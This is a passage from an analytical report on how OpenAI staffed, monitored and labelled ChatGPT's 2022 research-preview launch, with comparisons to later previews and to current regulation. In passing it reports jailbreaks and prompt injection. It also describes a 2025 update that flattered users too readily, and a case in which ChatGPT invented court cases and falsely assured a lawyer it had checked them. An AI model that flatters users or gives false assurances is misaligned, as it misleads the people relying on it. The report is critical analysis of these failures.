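OpenAI had a dozen safety staff and expected a few tens of thousands of users. A team of that size is consistent with the forecast, but nobody has described OpenAI using the forecast to decide the team's size.

The schedule alone could explain why the team did not grow. Even if someone had correctly predicted, on the day executives ordered the release, that ChatGPT would reach a million users, OpenAI could hardly have recruited and trained dozens of reviewers by the end of the month. It could have hired contractors for simple checks or borrowed some of the people testing GPT-4, but most of the team would have been the same.

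DALL·E is stronger evidence that the usage forecast was not the main reason the safety staff was small. By September 2022 it had a larger audience than ChatGPT would have in its first week, yet OpenAI's trust and safety staff was still small two months later. Images may have needed less human review than conversations, but OpenAI was clearly not hiring in proportion to its users, even when it knew how many it had.

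The shortage also outlasted the mistaken forecast. OpenAI knew within a week that it had a million users, yet in the spring it was still moving staff from work on one kind of abuse to another. Willner left in July 2023. After Altman returned as chief executive that November, the company appeared to have dropped a months-long search for a new head of trust and safety, according to The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*. That doesn't prove neglect, because OpenAI was reorganising its moderation at the same time, and hiring would have lagged behind ChatGPT's growth even if the company had tried hard. Still, if the low forecast had been the main problem, the shortage should have started to ease once OpenAI knew the real numbers.

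OpenAI was a small company, its chief executive wanted to keep it small, and it had a two-week schedule. These facts explain the size of the safety staff at least as well as the usage forecast does. The forecast matters more for how OpenAI used that staff, because it made limiting sign-ups to what a dozen people could handle look unnecessary.

### Detection and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still uses an internal version of its moderation system to check prompts, replies and uploads, according to its 2026 help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It still usually responds to a problem with a warning or a block. It may also stop a user from sharing the conversation, and it bans accounts for "egregious behavior" in what it calls a very limited set of circumstances. Automated systems and trained experts review reports from other users.

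OpenAI has also built up its investigations. By June 2026 it had an Intelligence and Investigations team, with members listed as speakers at an event it hosted (OpenAI, 2026). One of them, Albert Zhang, focuses on misuse by groups in China. The company has disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing reports on them in 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

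A scam operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* shows why this work needs people as well as a classifier. The scammers used OpenAI's models to create fake dating profiles, translate messages to their targets and write promotional material for fraudulent investments. Some also used ChatGPT for office work such as internal announcements and notes on staff discipline. A friendly message from a dating profile contains no hate, violence or self-harm, so it fell outside what the 2022 classifier was built to flag. An investigator can recognise the scam by looking at the accounts' activity as a whole.

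Investigators can also miss a problem because they are looking for something else. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article from November 2025, describes a period when OpenAI did not see how many users were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although self-harm had been one of the classifier's categories since before ChatGPT launched.

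## Monitoring use and responding when the forecast fails

OpenAI could not move staff or limit access until somebody noticed that the forecast was wrong. Turley did not realize this until the fourth day. He had first suspected a broken dashboard, then a local craze in Japan, and then a passing fad.

These were sensible guesses, and staff could have checked two of them quickly. The Verge reported a crash within hours of the launch, which was good evidence of real traffic because a faulty counter wouldn't crash a server. A count of new accounts by country would have shown whether the craze extended beyond Japan. The fad was harder to rule out, because nobody can tell on day three whether people will still be coming back in a month. In an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, Nick Turley remembered seeing that people were returning and not understanding why.

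At the Christmas party, Altman was still telling staff that interest in ChatGPT would fade. For safety purposes, staff didn't need to know whether he was right. Even if a million people lost interest after a week, they would already have received a week of answers, including any harmful ones. The likelihood of a fad was a reason not to hire permanent reviewers, but not to delay temporary measures.

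OpenAI needed to monitor the load on its servers, the number and kinds of people using ChatGPT, and the harm ChatGPT was causing or helping people cause. Overload was the easiest to notice because an overloaded service stops working.

### Overload and the capacity page

Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that "nothing was really set up to run a product." He said ChatGPT ran short of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run the model) and database connections, while also hitting limits on how many requests it could send to outside suppliers in a given period. More chips alone would therefore not have kept the site up.

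The load was also hard to predict. Evan Morikawa, an OpenAI engineering manager, said in LeadDev's *How OpenAI fought off security threats and GPU shortages to scale ChatGPT* (2023) that summarising an essay puts very different demands on the hardware from writing one. The same number of users could therefore strain different parts of the system at different times, and bottlenecks appeared without a pattern.

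OpenAI's Applied group had about 30 engineers, who also ran the API and DALL·E. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the company had given the ChatGPT team its own code and a new cluster of machines so it could work like a start-up. This helped the team build quickly but probably left it with fewer tested tools when the traffic arrived.

Many users saw an error page. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Too Popular for Its Own Good* reports that ChatGPT began responding badly in the middle of its reporter's conversation. He logged out and could not get back in, and he saw a message with the words "hang tight". The service returned within hours. The following Monday it went down for about an hour, and users reported problems for at least eight hours afterwards. By then the error page included a short poem, which Turley thought GPT-3 had written. Staff called the page the "fail whale",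 the nickname of an error page from Twitter's early years.

The capacity page got OpenAI through the winter break, but when staff returned they decided that ChatGPT could not keep going down. Turley told Lenny's Podcast that paid subscriptions began as a way to turn away less serious users. He settled on $20 a month after posting a four-question pricing form on Discord, a chat service. OpenAI launched the subscription in February 2023, but the outages continued. An incident on 23 February lasted nearly three hours, and ChatGPT was still running poorly as developers' traffic recovered, according to OpenAI's *Outage on multiple models* (2023).

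### Whether the shortages limited harm

Morikawa said ChatGPT could have grown more and faster if OpenAI had not had to limit usage because it had too few GPUs. The shortages must have prevented some harm by keeping people from using ChatGPT.

But this was a poor limit because it restricted how many people could use ChatGPT at once, not how many could use it in total. Someone turned away at noon could get in at midnight, so a very large number of people could still use it. People who wanted to misuse the model, or had come to depend on it, were also presumably more likely to keep trying than people with an idle question, and so more likely to get in.

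OpenAI's engineers were working around the clock to remove the limit, whether or not anyone had fixed the model's faults. Outages also made monitoring harder because people who couldn't log in left no record of what they wanted to ask.

If OpenAI had chosen a cap, it could have limited the number of users to what its reviewers could handle, admitted a mix of countries and languages, and let in fewer people after finding a serious fault. The accidental limit's one practical advantage was that it took effect immediately, without any executive's approval.

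### Counting users and seeing what they do

In their 2023 Atlantic article, Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's traffic-monitoring tool failed repeatedly and that, even when it worked, employees struggled to understand in detail what users were doing. The article relied heavily on unnamed employees, but Turley's recollections make the claim plausible. He told The New York Times, in an interview that Khaleej Times reprinted, that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI probably would not have paid for such basic figures if its own tools had been providing them reliably.

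Lenny's Newsletter also lists TikTok comments as a primary channel for early user research. Turley's distrust of the dashboard on day one is weaker support for the Atlantic report, because he suspected the numbers were too high and they were apparently correct.

Turley said the decision to measure the audience was "controversial at the time". Researchers had judged demonstrations by whether they impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used them. That attitude is reasonable in a laboratory that publishes research but bad for a company running a public service.

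Turley recalled that within a month or two it was very clear to OpenAI that most people were using ChatGPT for work such as writing, coding and analysis. This was a more direct view of users than OpenAI had through the API, where their complaints went to developers first. But knowing the most common uses doesn't help much in finding a small number of people in trouble. Figures on age and language would have been more useful for that.

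A company can also misjudge safety by relying on usage figures. Before releasing the flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI tested it on some users while others kept the old version. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version validated people too readily, but OpenAI released it anyway. People return more often to a product that helps them, but also to one they have become dependent on, so a company needs a separate measure of harm.

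### Finding and fixing harmful answers

From launch, the moderation classifier screened for hate, violence and other listed harms. OpenAI relied heavily on the public to find failures that fell outside those categories or got past the classifier. Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after launch, staff looked at some of the most terrible examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Leike said that some had gone viral on Twitter and others came from people who contacted OpenAI quietly.

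Many of the examples were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Agarwal said the team had not completely missed this problem, since users had to try convoluted methods to make ChatGPT say something bad. That difficulty makes ordinary users unlikely to write such a prompt by accident, but it offers less protection once somebody posts one that works, because other people can copy it.

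Staff added the jailbreaks they found to the data for training and testing later models. They also used adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another by writing text meant to make it misbehave. Researchers add the successful attacks to the target's training data so it learns to resist them. This lets them find new attacks without waiting for the public to do so. Leike expected adversarial training to make jailbreaking much harder, but he was not sure jailbreaking would ever go away entirely.

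These fixes helped users only after OpenAI had trained and released an updated model. The Pragmatic Engineer's timeline lists performance updates and conversation history in December 2022, and improvements to factual accuracy in January. Agarwal, who had thought the familiar faults were acceptable in a research preview, said ChatGPT's popularity had made many known issues "bubble up and become critical".

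OpenAI also had to decide what to do about abusers it had caught. A company that acts on abuse also shows abusers what it can detect. Morikawa told LeadDev that attackers would know immediately if OpenAI blocked them, and would adapt. In one case the security team sent attackers cat-themed responses instead, and one of them wrote back with suggestions for next time.

Examples from Twitter can show that a failure happens, but not how often. People post answers that are funny or outrageous, so the failures staff saw there were not a representative sample. A random sample of conversations would have helped to correct this bias, and OpenAI had already warned users that its trainers might read what they typed.

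OpenAI's safety team analysed such a sample in 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, reviewers who read the conversations of 10,000 random users would expect to find about seven such cases. Seven cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.14% for the true rate. The rate in 2022 may have been much lower, since OpenAI had not yet made the chatbot so warm and friendly, but a sample of this size can still reveal a problem that nobody has posted about.

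OpenAI had reason to look for distressed users from the start. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She did so after people had begun forming attachments to Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's models. She found the replies were sometimes disturbing and detailed. Some of the later harm to users, she told The New York Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet more than two years after launch, one of the first signs OpenAI had of the 2025 crisis was a series of strange emails that users sent to Altman and other executives.

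OpenAI has since widened its search to include discussions of suicide and self-harm. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company also flags conversations in which someone plans to harm others, and human reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that a message may seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. Viral screenshots would rarely reveal such a pattern.

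### The choices on day three

Day three was Friday 2 December. If the first million users signed up at an even pace over five days, about 600,000 had accounts by the end of that day. If sign-ups doubled every day, about 226,000 did. Either number was far above the forecast, though very small compared with later numbers.

OpenAI carried on, which was easy to defend at the time. Staff had expected the faults they knew about, interest might fade on its own, and more users meant more feedback. Staff had also heard of no disaster, but this was weak reassurance because they had few ways to find out about harm that nobody reported.

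Withdrawing ChatGPT would have been the right response to evidence of serious and irreversible harm, though Meta had withdrawn Galactica on much weaker grounds two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Without evidence of such harm, a withdrawal would have ended the feedback almost as soon as it began. Turley told BG2Pod that OpenAI had planned a gentler end, winding the demo down after a month, but that the plan lapsed because people liked the product. The end of that month would have been a natural time to decide deliberately whether the safeguards were good enough for a permanent service.

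Moving staff to ChatGPT made sense whether it was a fad or a lasting success, because they could return to their old work if interest faded. The best candidates were the people testing GPT-4. Moving them would have slowed the testing of a more powerful model, but GPT-4 was more than three months from release, so reassigning them for two or three weeks seems acceptable.

Closing sign-ups would have stopped the number of accounts from growing. A waiting list would have let OpenAI admit people in batches as it added reviewers and fixed faults. A cap at the end of day three would have kept the number of accounts to at most 2% of the 30 million users that The New York Times reported two months later.

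A cap would also have had drawbacks. Some people would have bought or shared accounts, which makes abuse harder to trace, and others would have gone without something useful. Feedback would have arrived more slowly. But OpenAI was already turning people away with the capacity page, so it already had some of the drawbacks of a waiting list.

There is little sign that OpenAI considered this. Lenny's Newsletter lists "not having a waitlist" among the accidental decisions that Turley discussed. A year later, the company slowed a release when its servers were under strain. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO says custom GPTs delayed due to heavier than expected usage* reports that it postponed a staggered rollout of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, because people were using its new tools more than it had expected.

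Given what staff could have known that Friday, the best choice would have been to start a waiting list and borrow some reviewers. OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of growth if the craze had faded, but would have had more reviewers in place before most users arrived if it had lasted. The case is less clear in hindsight, because no catastrophe from ChatGPT's first weeks has come to light and a waiting list would have delayed access for millions of people.

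### How a threshold fixed in advance would have worked

OpenAI could have made some of these decisions before the launch by agreeing what it would do if sign-ups passed a certain number. Suppose it had forecast 30,000 users in the first week and set thresholds at three and ten times that, the factors used in the narrow and wide forecasts earlier. The table shows when ChatGPT would have crossed each threshold on the two growth paths above.

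| Sign-ups | Agreed response | Chance of crossing, narrow forecast | Chance of crossing, wide forecast | Crossed, even growth | Crossed, daily doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Review safety staffing within a day | 16% | 32% | Day one | Day two |
| 300,000 | Start a waiting list until the review is finished | 2% | 16% | Day two | Day four |

Usage would cross the lower threshold fairly often even if the forecast was sound, so the response should cause little disruption, as a staffing meeting would. Stronger measures, such as shutting down the service, belong at higher thresholds, where a crossing is better evidence that something unusual is happening.

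Under this rule, the staffing review would have been due before anyone had explained the number, while Turley still suspected a broken dashboard or a craze in Japan. The rule would also have to cover missing data. If the monitoring tool goes down for several hours during a surge, staff should assume that sign-ups have crossed the threshold until they can show otherwise. The plan would also have to name the people who receive the alert, because some safety employees did not know about the launch.

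The rule would have been most useful for things OpenAI could do quickly, such as borrowing staff or closing sign-ups. Because the number of accounts is a crude guide to harm, a second threshold could depend on how many flagged conversations had waited more than a day for review, which would show directly whether the safety team was falling behind.

OpenAI now uses broadly similar preset thresholds for its customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier assesses the risk of requests that developers send to GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Developers therefore know the consequences in advance, and OpenAI doesn't have to devise a response to each case.

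A company can still abandon its own rule when following it would limit the company's success. Hao told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT's growth drove two factions at OpenAI further apart. One wanted to build on the momentum with more products, while the other saw abusive and unexpected uses as proof that the company should slow down. A proposal to pause sign-ups during that argument would have looked like a victory for one side. Before the launch, hardly anyone would have had a reason to object to a waiting list starting at 300,000 users, because staff who expected 30,000 would have thought they were giving up almost nothing.

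## Judging what a research-preview label can justify

Calling a release a "research preview" can justify less testing only if the company also sets a real limit on who gets access, how many people do, what they may use the system for, or how long the release lasts. The label alone doesn't commit the company to any of these. A waiting list that starts at 300,000 users, for example, is a commitment that outsiders can check.

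### Why a limit can replace some testing

By the rule of three, n clean test prompts show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If people then use the model E times, they may encounter up to

3E/n

failures. A company that runs half as many tests can keep this figure the same by halving E. Exposure is roughly the number of people, times the uses per person per day, times the number of days, so a cap on users or an end date reduces it directly. A preview for 10,000 people lasting 30 days has a hundredth of the exposure of a release to 100,000 people lasting 300 days. It could meet the same limit on failures with a hundredth of the clean prompts.

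Restrictions on who can use a preview, and for what, mainly reduce the harm each failure does. A researcher looking for errors will probably check a false answer, and a hospital barred from using the preview in patient care can't injure patients with it.

This trade stops working when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, capping it at 10,000 users offers little protection, because one malicious user is enough. The company then has to choose its users carefully or test the model as thoroughly as it would for a general release.

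### ChatGPT's launch terms

OpenAI set hardly any such limits in November 2022. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use ChatGPT for free, as The Decoder reported at launch, and there was no cap on accounts. The launch post gave no end date for the preview. Turley's plan to wind the demo down after a month was internal, so nobody outside could hold the company to it.

OpenAI came closest to limiting what ChatGPT was used for when it told new users that the system was not meant to give advice, but they could still ask for advice and often get it. Its content rules and moderation filter restricted users more. But OpenAI also had content rules for finished products on its API, so such rules can't explain why a preview would need less testing than a product.

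The label therefore gave OpenAI no good reason to test less. Its case for less testing had to rest on the comparison with GPT-3.5 and the usage forecast, even though Agarwal later said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. A forecast of 30,000 users implies the same launch-day exposure as a cap of 30,000, but only the cap keeps exposure low if a million people turn up.

### When the preview ended

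OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the preview. *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), published on 1 February, nine weeks after launch, came closest. It offered subscribers access at peak times, faster replies and new features first for $20 a month. In it, OpenAI referred to the preview in the past tense, saying it had launched ChatGPT that way to learn and that millions of people had since given feedback. An OpenAI statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East also used the past tense. OpenAI may have meant that the preview was over, or it may just have been looking back on the first two months.

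ChatGPT was evidently still showing its "free research preview" text three weeks after launch. On 21 December 2022 a developer updated a Firefox add-on whose only function was to hide that text, according to its listing, *Remove ChatGPT Info* (Nesae, 2022). The listing shows only four users, so it is little evidence of whether people found the text annoying. In May 2023 the IT staff at Western University of Health Sciences were still telling people that "the research preview is free to use" in the university's *ChatGPT FAQ*, though they may have copied an older answer from OpenAI.

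On 30 May, *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023) quoted the warning at the bottom of each ChatGPT page, and the warning did not include the words "research preview". But Willison quoted only the warning, and paying subscribers may have seen a different footer from free users. The evidence is too weak to say in which month the label disappeared.

The commercial change is easier to date. In the February post, OpenAI listed drafting, programming and brainstorming among the "professional use-cases" in which people found ChatGPT valuable. Two months earlier it had promised no reliability, and now it was charging for access at times when free users might be turned away. OpenAI called the subscription a pilot, so it still considered part of the service provisional. But a company that sells a system for professional work can't reasonably excuse thin testing by calling the system a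 demo.

When OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT, it would also have been a natural time to publish whatever tests existed. Six weeks later OpenAI published a system card, but it covered GPT-4, which Tech Policy Press noted was the model behind the paid version. The free version used a different model, and its users had no comparable account of that model's risks.

### What the label did for users

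The label and the notices that came with it warned users honestly. Altman was even blunter in a December 2022 tweet quoted by Fast Company Middle East, calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited" but "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness". The label also matched what most staff believed about the release. Presenting the same model as a finished assistant would have misled people more.

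An honest warning can excuse faults that users notice, such as an outage, an overlong answer or missing old conversations, because users can decide whether to put up with them. Users can't make that choice about an invented fact when they don't realise it is invented.

Willison discusses a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some people argued that the lawyer should have read the warning at the bottom of every page. But ChatGPT had also generated a false assurance that it had double-checked one of the cases, and that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, legal databases the model couldn't access. It's easy to see why such a specific assurance was more persuasive than a general warning.

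One lawyer's mistake shows that a trained professional could miss or ignore the warning in work where errors have serious consequences, but it can't show how often people relied on ChatGPT when they shouldn't have.

A warning also can't easily make up for a much larger audience. Suppose harm from false answers grows in proportion to the number of users. If the audience grows from 30,000 to a million, a warning would have to prevent 97% of the harm to keep the total at what 30,000 unwarned users would suffer. With 30 million users, it would have to prevent 99.9%. A line of small text is very unlikely to work that well, and it does nothing about people who want harmful answers.

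OpenAI could have given better warnings. Willison proposed placing them beside the answers they applied to, so that someone asking for legal precedents would be warned that ChatGPT was very likely to invent cases. He thought this might take hundreds of different warnings and a language model to choose between them, but OpenAI could have added them without retraining ChatGPT. In July 2023 he saw that Anthropic's Claude had begun showing a notice that it could not visit links. In his example, Claude still invented a summary of a web page that did not exist, but the notice gave the reader a reason to doubt it.

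James Vincent's Verge article, as copied on The Verge Today, partly blames journalists who portrayed chatbots as human-like intelligences. But he also held OpenAI responsible, writing that it needed to recognise that people were using ChatGPT as a search engine. By May 2023 this was a fair criticism, because OpenAI had had six months to see how people used the system. The research-preview label did not require OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards when the audience passed 100,000, a million or 30 million.

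### How other previews compare

The table covers releases that companies called previews or experimental, along with Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google first gave only to selected users.

| Release | Who could use it at first | Cap on numbers | Limit on use | End date given | Safety information published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Staff and selected outsiders | About 400 people | Non-commercial only | No | Risk document at launch |
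| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone with an OpenAI account | None | Content rules only | No | List of limitations, no test results |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Paying subscribers and developers | None | Content rules only | No | System card at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Paying subscribers, then all users within days | None | Content rules only | No | Model card after three weeks |
| Codex, May 2025 | Paying subscribers | None | Coding tasks | No | Addendum to a system card at launch |
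| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | Set by selection | Mainly cyber defence | No | Test scores at announcement |

Only DALL·E 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon began with a real limit on how many people could use them. None of the six had an end date, which is the easiest limit to set but arguably the hardest for a company to keep to if the release succeeds.

DALL·E 2 is the most useful comparison because OpenAI also called it a research preview, seven months before ChatGPT. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws in the model. One of their main suggestions was to release it only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed, so the testing determined the terms of the release. With ChatGPT, executives ordered a public launch before most of the red-teaming began.

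OpenAI let outside scholars probe GPT-3 for bias while commercial customers were already using it. Agarwal told Vox in 2021 that "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI did change this for DALL·E 2, but it released ChatGPT to everyone and relied on users to find many of the model's faults.

When OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week in May 2022, Jang wrote that the company hoped to go faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. The expansion it announced on 20 July was hardly gradual. OpenAI said it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks, whereas at the original pace it would have admitted about 9,000 more people between May and the announcement.

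But OpenAI changed more than the number of users. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) stopped calling the system a research preview, allowed commercial use and described safeguards added beforehand. Early users only had to agree not to share photorealistic images of faces. Such an agreement may be enough for a few hundred selected users, but it would not be enough for a million strangers. For the beta, OpenAI rejected uploads containing realistic faces and used software to prevent photorealistic images of real people.

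DALL·E's audience kept growing after OpenAI dropped the waitlist in September. By 3 November it had passed 3 million people, about double the figure five weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Two weeks later, executives ordered the release of ChatGPT.

DALL·E 2's limits restricted what users could do with it, but the publicity could still encourage competitors, and the same would be true of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in its DALL·E 2 risk document that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers wanted to release DALL·E 2 because rivals were catching up.

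Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a label can delay the publication of safety results. In *Gemini 2.5*, published on 25 March 2025, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced an "experimental" version of what he called Google's most intelligent model. At first it was available only to people paying $19.99 a month, but four days later Google opened it to all Gemini users. 9to5Google reported that Google wanted the model in more people's hands "asap".

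Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company had already done safety testing and red-teaming, and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a retelling by All Global News, gives the purpose of an experimental release as gathering feedback. Google was therefore using the label to justify publishing later, not testing less. This is easier to defend, but outsiders couldn't check the tests. The explanation also didn't fit Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and had no model card either.

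Google had promised more than this at the White House in 2023, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). It committed to publish reports, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote makes no exception for experimental models. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would accept a car or plane maker bringing a product to market and looking into its safety later.

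Google released a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April and denied breaking its commitments. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager". He thought that Google either had not finished its tests or had adopted a policy of withholding results until a full release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after general availability, and Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, also described a policy of publishing such reports only for models past the experimental stage. This supports Bankston's second explanation without ruling out the first. When the card came out, the model had been open to all Gemini users for more than two weeks, so the "experimental" label indicated very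 little about how many people could use it.

GPT-4.5 and Codex show that OpenAI could again call a release a research preview and still publish its tests. It released GPT-4.5 under that label in February 2025, first to developers and subscribers paying $200 a month, and published a system card the same day. A high price reduces the initial audience but doesn't cap it. Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model behind Copilot, became a research preview that May. OpenAI published a safety addendum at launch and initially blocked the agent's internet access while it worked. The company announced general availability in October, which gave the Codex preview a clear end that ChatGPT's preview never had.

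OpenAI was not always so prompt. Nolan and Kahn reported that it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

Gemini 4 Carbon began with a much narrower audience. Google announced it on 28 October 2026 for a subset of cyber defenders and planned to widen access gradually through its Fairwind Program, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. It also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. Limiting early access makes sense for a model that can find and exploit security flaws, because a single malicious user could do a lot of damage and defenders get time to repair their systems.

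The selected users had a thirteen-day head start. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also describes a wide release after the limited one. Thirteen days may be enough to patch some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a patch.

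The scores that TrustList lists also don't show whether the model refuses malicious users. Google reported that the model scored 54.8% with its guardrails off on ExploitGym, a test of its ability to exploit vulnerabilities. A high score is a reason for caution about who gets access, but it doesn't show how well the guardrails work when they are on, which matters most once the public can use the model. Google also reported that no attacks succeeded on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That test measures only protection against one kind of attack on users.

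Companies can also restrict a system's strongest version. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Google gave the Gemini model that had won a gold medal in a mathematics competition only to selected mathematicians and researchers, while subscribers got a faster, weaker variant. Other previews have little to do with danger. In June 2026 OpenAI offered business customers with access to Codex a website-building tool "in preview", which probably meant only that the tool was new.

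### What the label does under current rules

A company launching something like ChatGPT today would have to consider its own safety policy and the law in California and the European Union. Calling the product a "preview" does not by itself change how any of these apply, but actual limits on the release sometimes do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for assessing severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The April 2025 version covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and makes no exception for previews. Whether a model counts as "frontier" therefore matters more than whether it is called a preview. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI could have said the same of ChatGPT in 2022, since it already had GPT-4.

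The framework also requires a new assessment after some changes to how OpenAI deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it. The examples do not include growth in the number of users. The framework does not cover false medical or legal answers, however many people receive them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. But the law does not count it as deployment when a company gives outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model.

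This exception could help a genuine research preview. It could plausibly have covered the few hundred testers of DALL·E 2. OpenAI could also have cited its wish for feedback on ChatGPT, but it would have struggled to argue that millions of people writing emails and essays were mainly evaluating a model. How many people use a product and what they do with it would be better evidence of its main purpose than the label.

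The EU's AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A free public chatbot would very probably qualify for neither exclusion. The Act treats a model as being on the market if a company supplies it in the course of commercial activity, even for free. A private test is more likely to qualify, though the exclusion for pre-market testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

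If today's California and EU rules had applied in 2022, the amount of computation used to train ChatGPT's model would have mattered more than its label. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold. Unless GPT-3.5 took far more, ChatGPT would not have been subject to California's reporting duty or the EU's presumption.

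Another EU rule fits ChatGPT better. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk after considering, among other things, how many registered users it has. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. This rule is the closest of these to a growth threshold, but it depends on a Commission decision, which might easily take longer than the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users.

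### A checklist for preview labels

A company that wants a preview label to justify lighter testing should publish five things with it:

- **An access cap.** The company should state how many people can join and how it will choose them. For ChatGPT, 100,000 accounts would have matched the server capacity that Hao reported and exceeded most staff forecasts.
- **A purpose.** It should say what it wants to learn and which uses it has not tested. If those uses could cause serious harm, it should block them where it can instead of relying on a notice.
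- **An end date.** Access should stop on that date unless the company publishes a decision to continue. The end of December 2022 would have suited OpenAI's plan for a month-long demo.
- **A growth threshold.** The company should name the level of use that triggers a safety review, and pause sign-ups if the review is late.
- **Published tests.** On or before the first day, it should report what testers tried, how often the model failed and what they left untested. If it can't publish a dangerous detail, it should say who outside the company has seen it.
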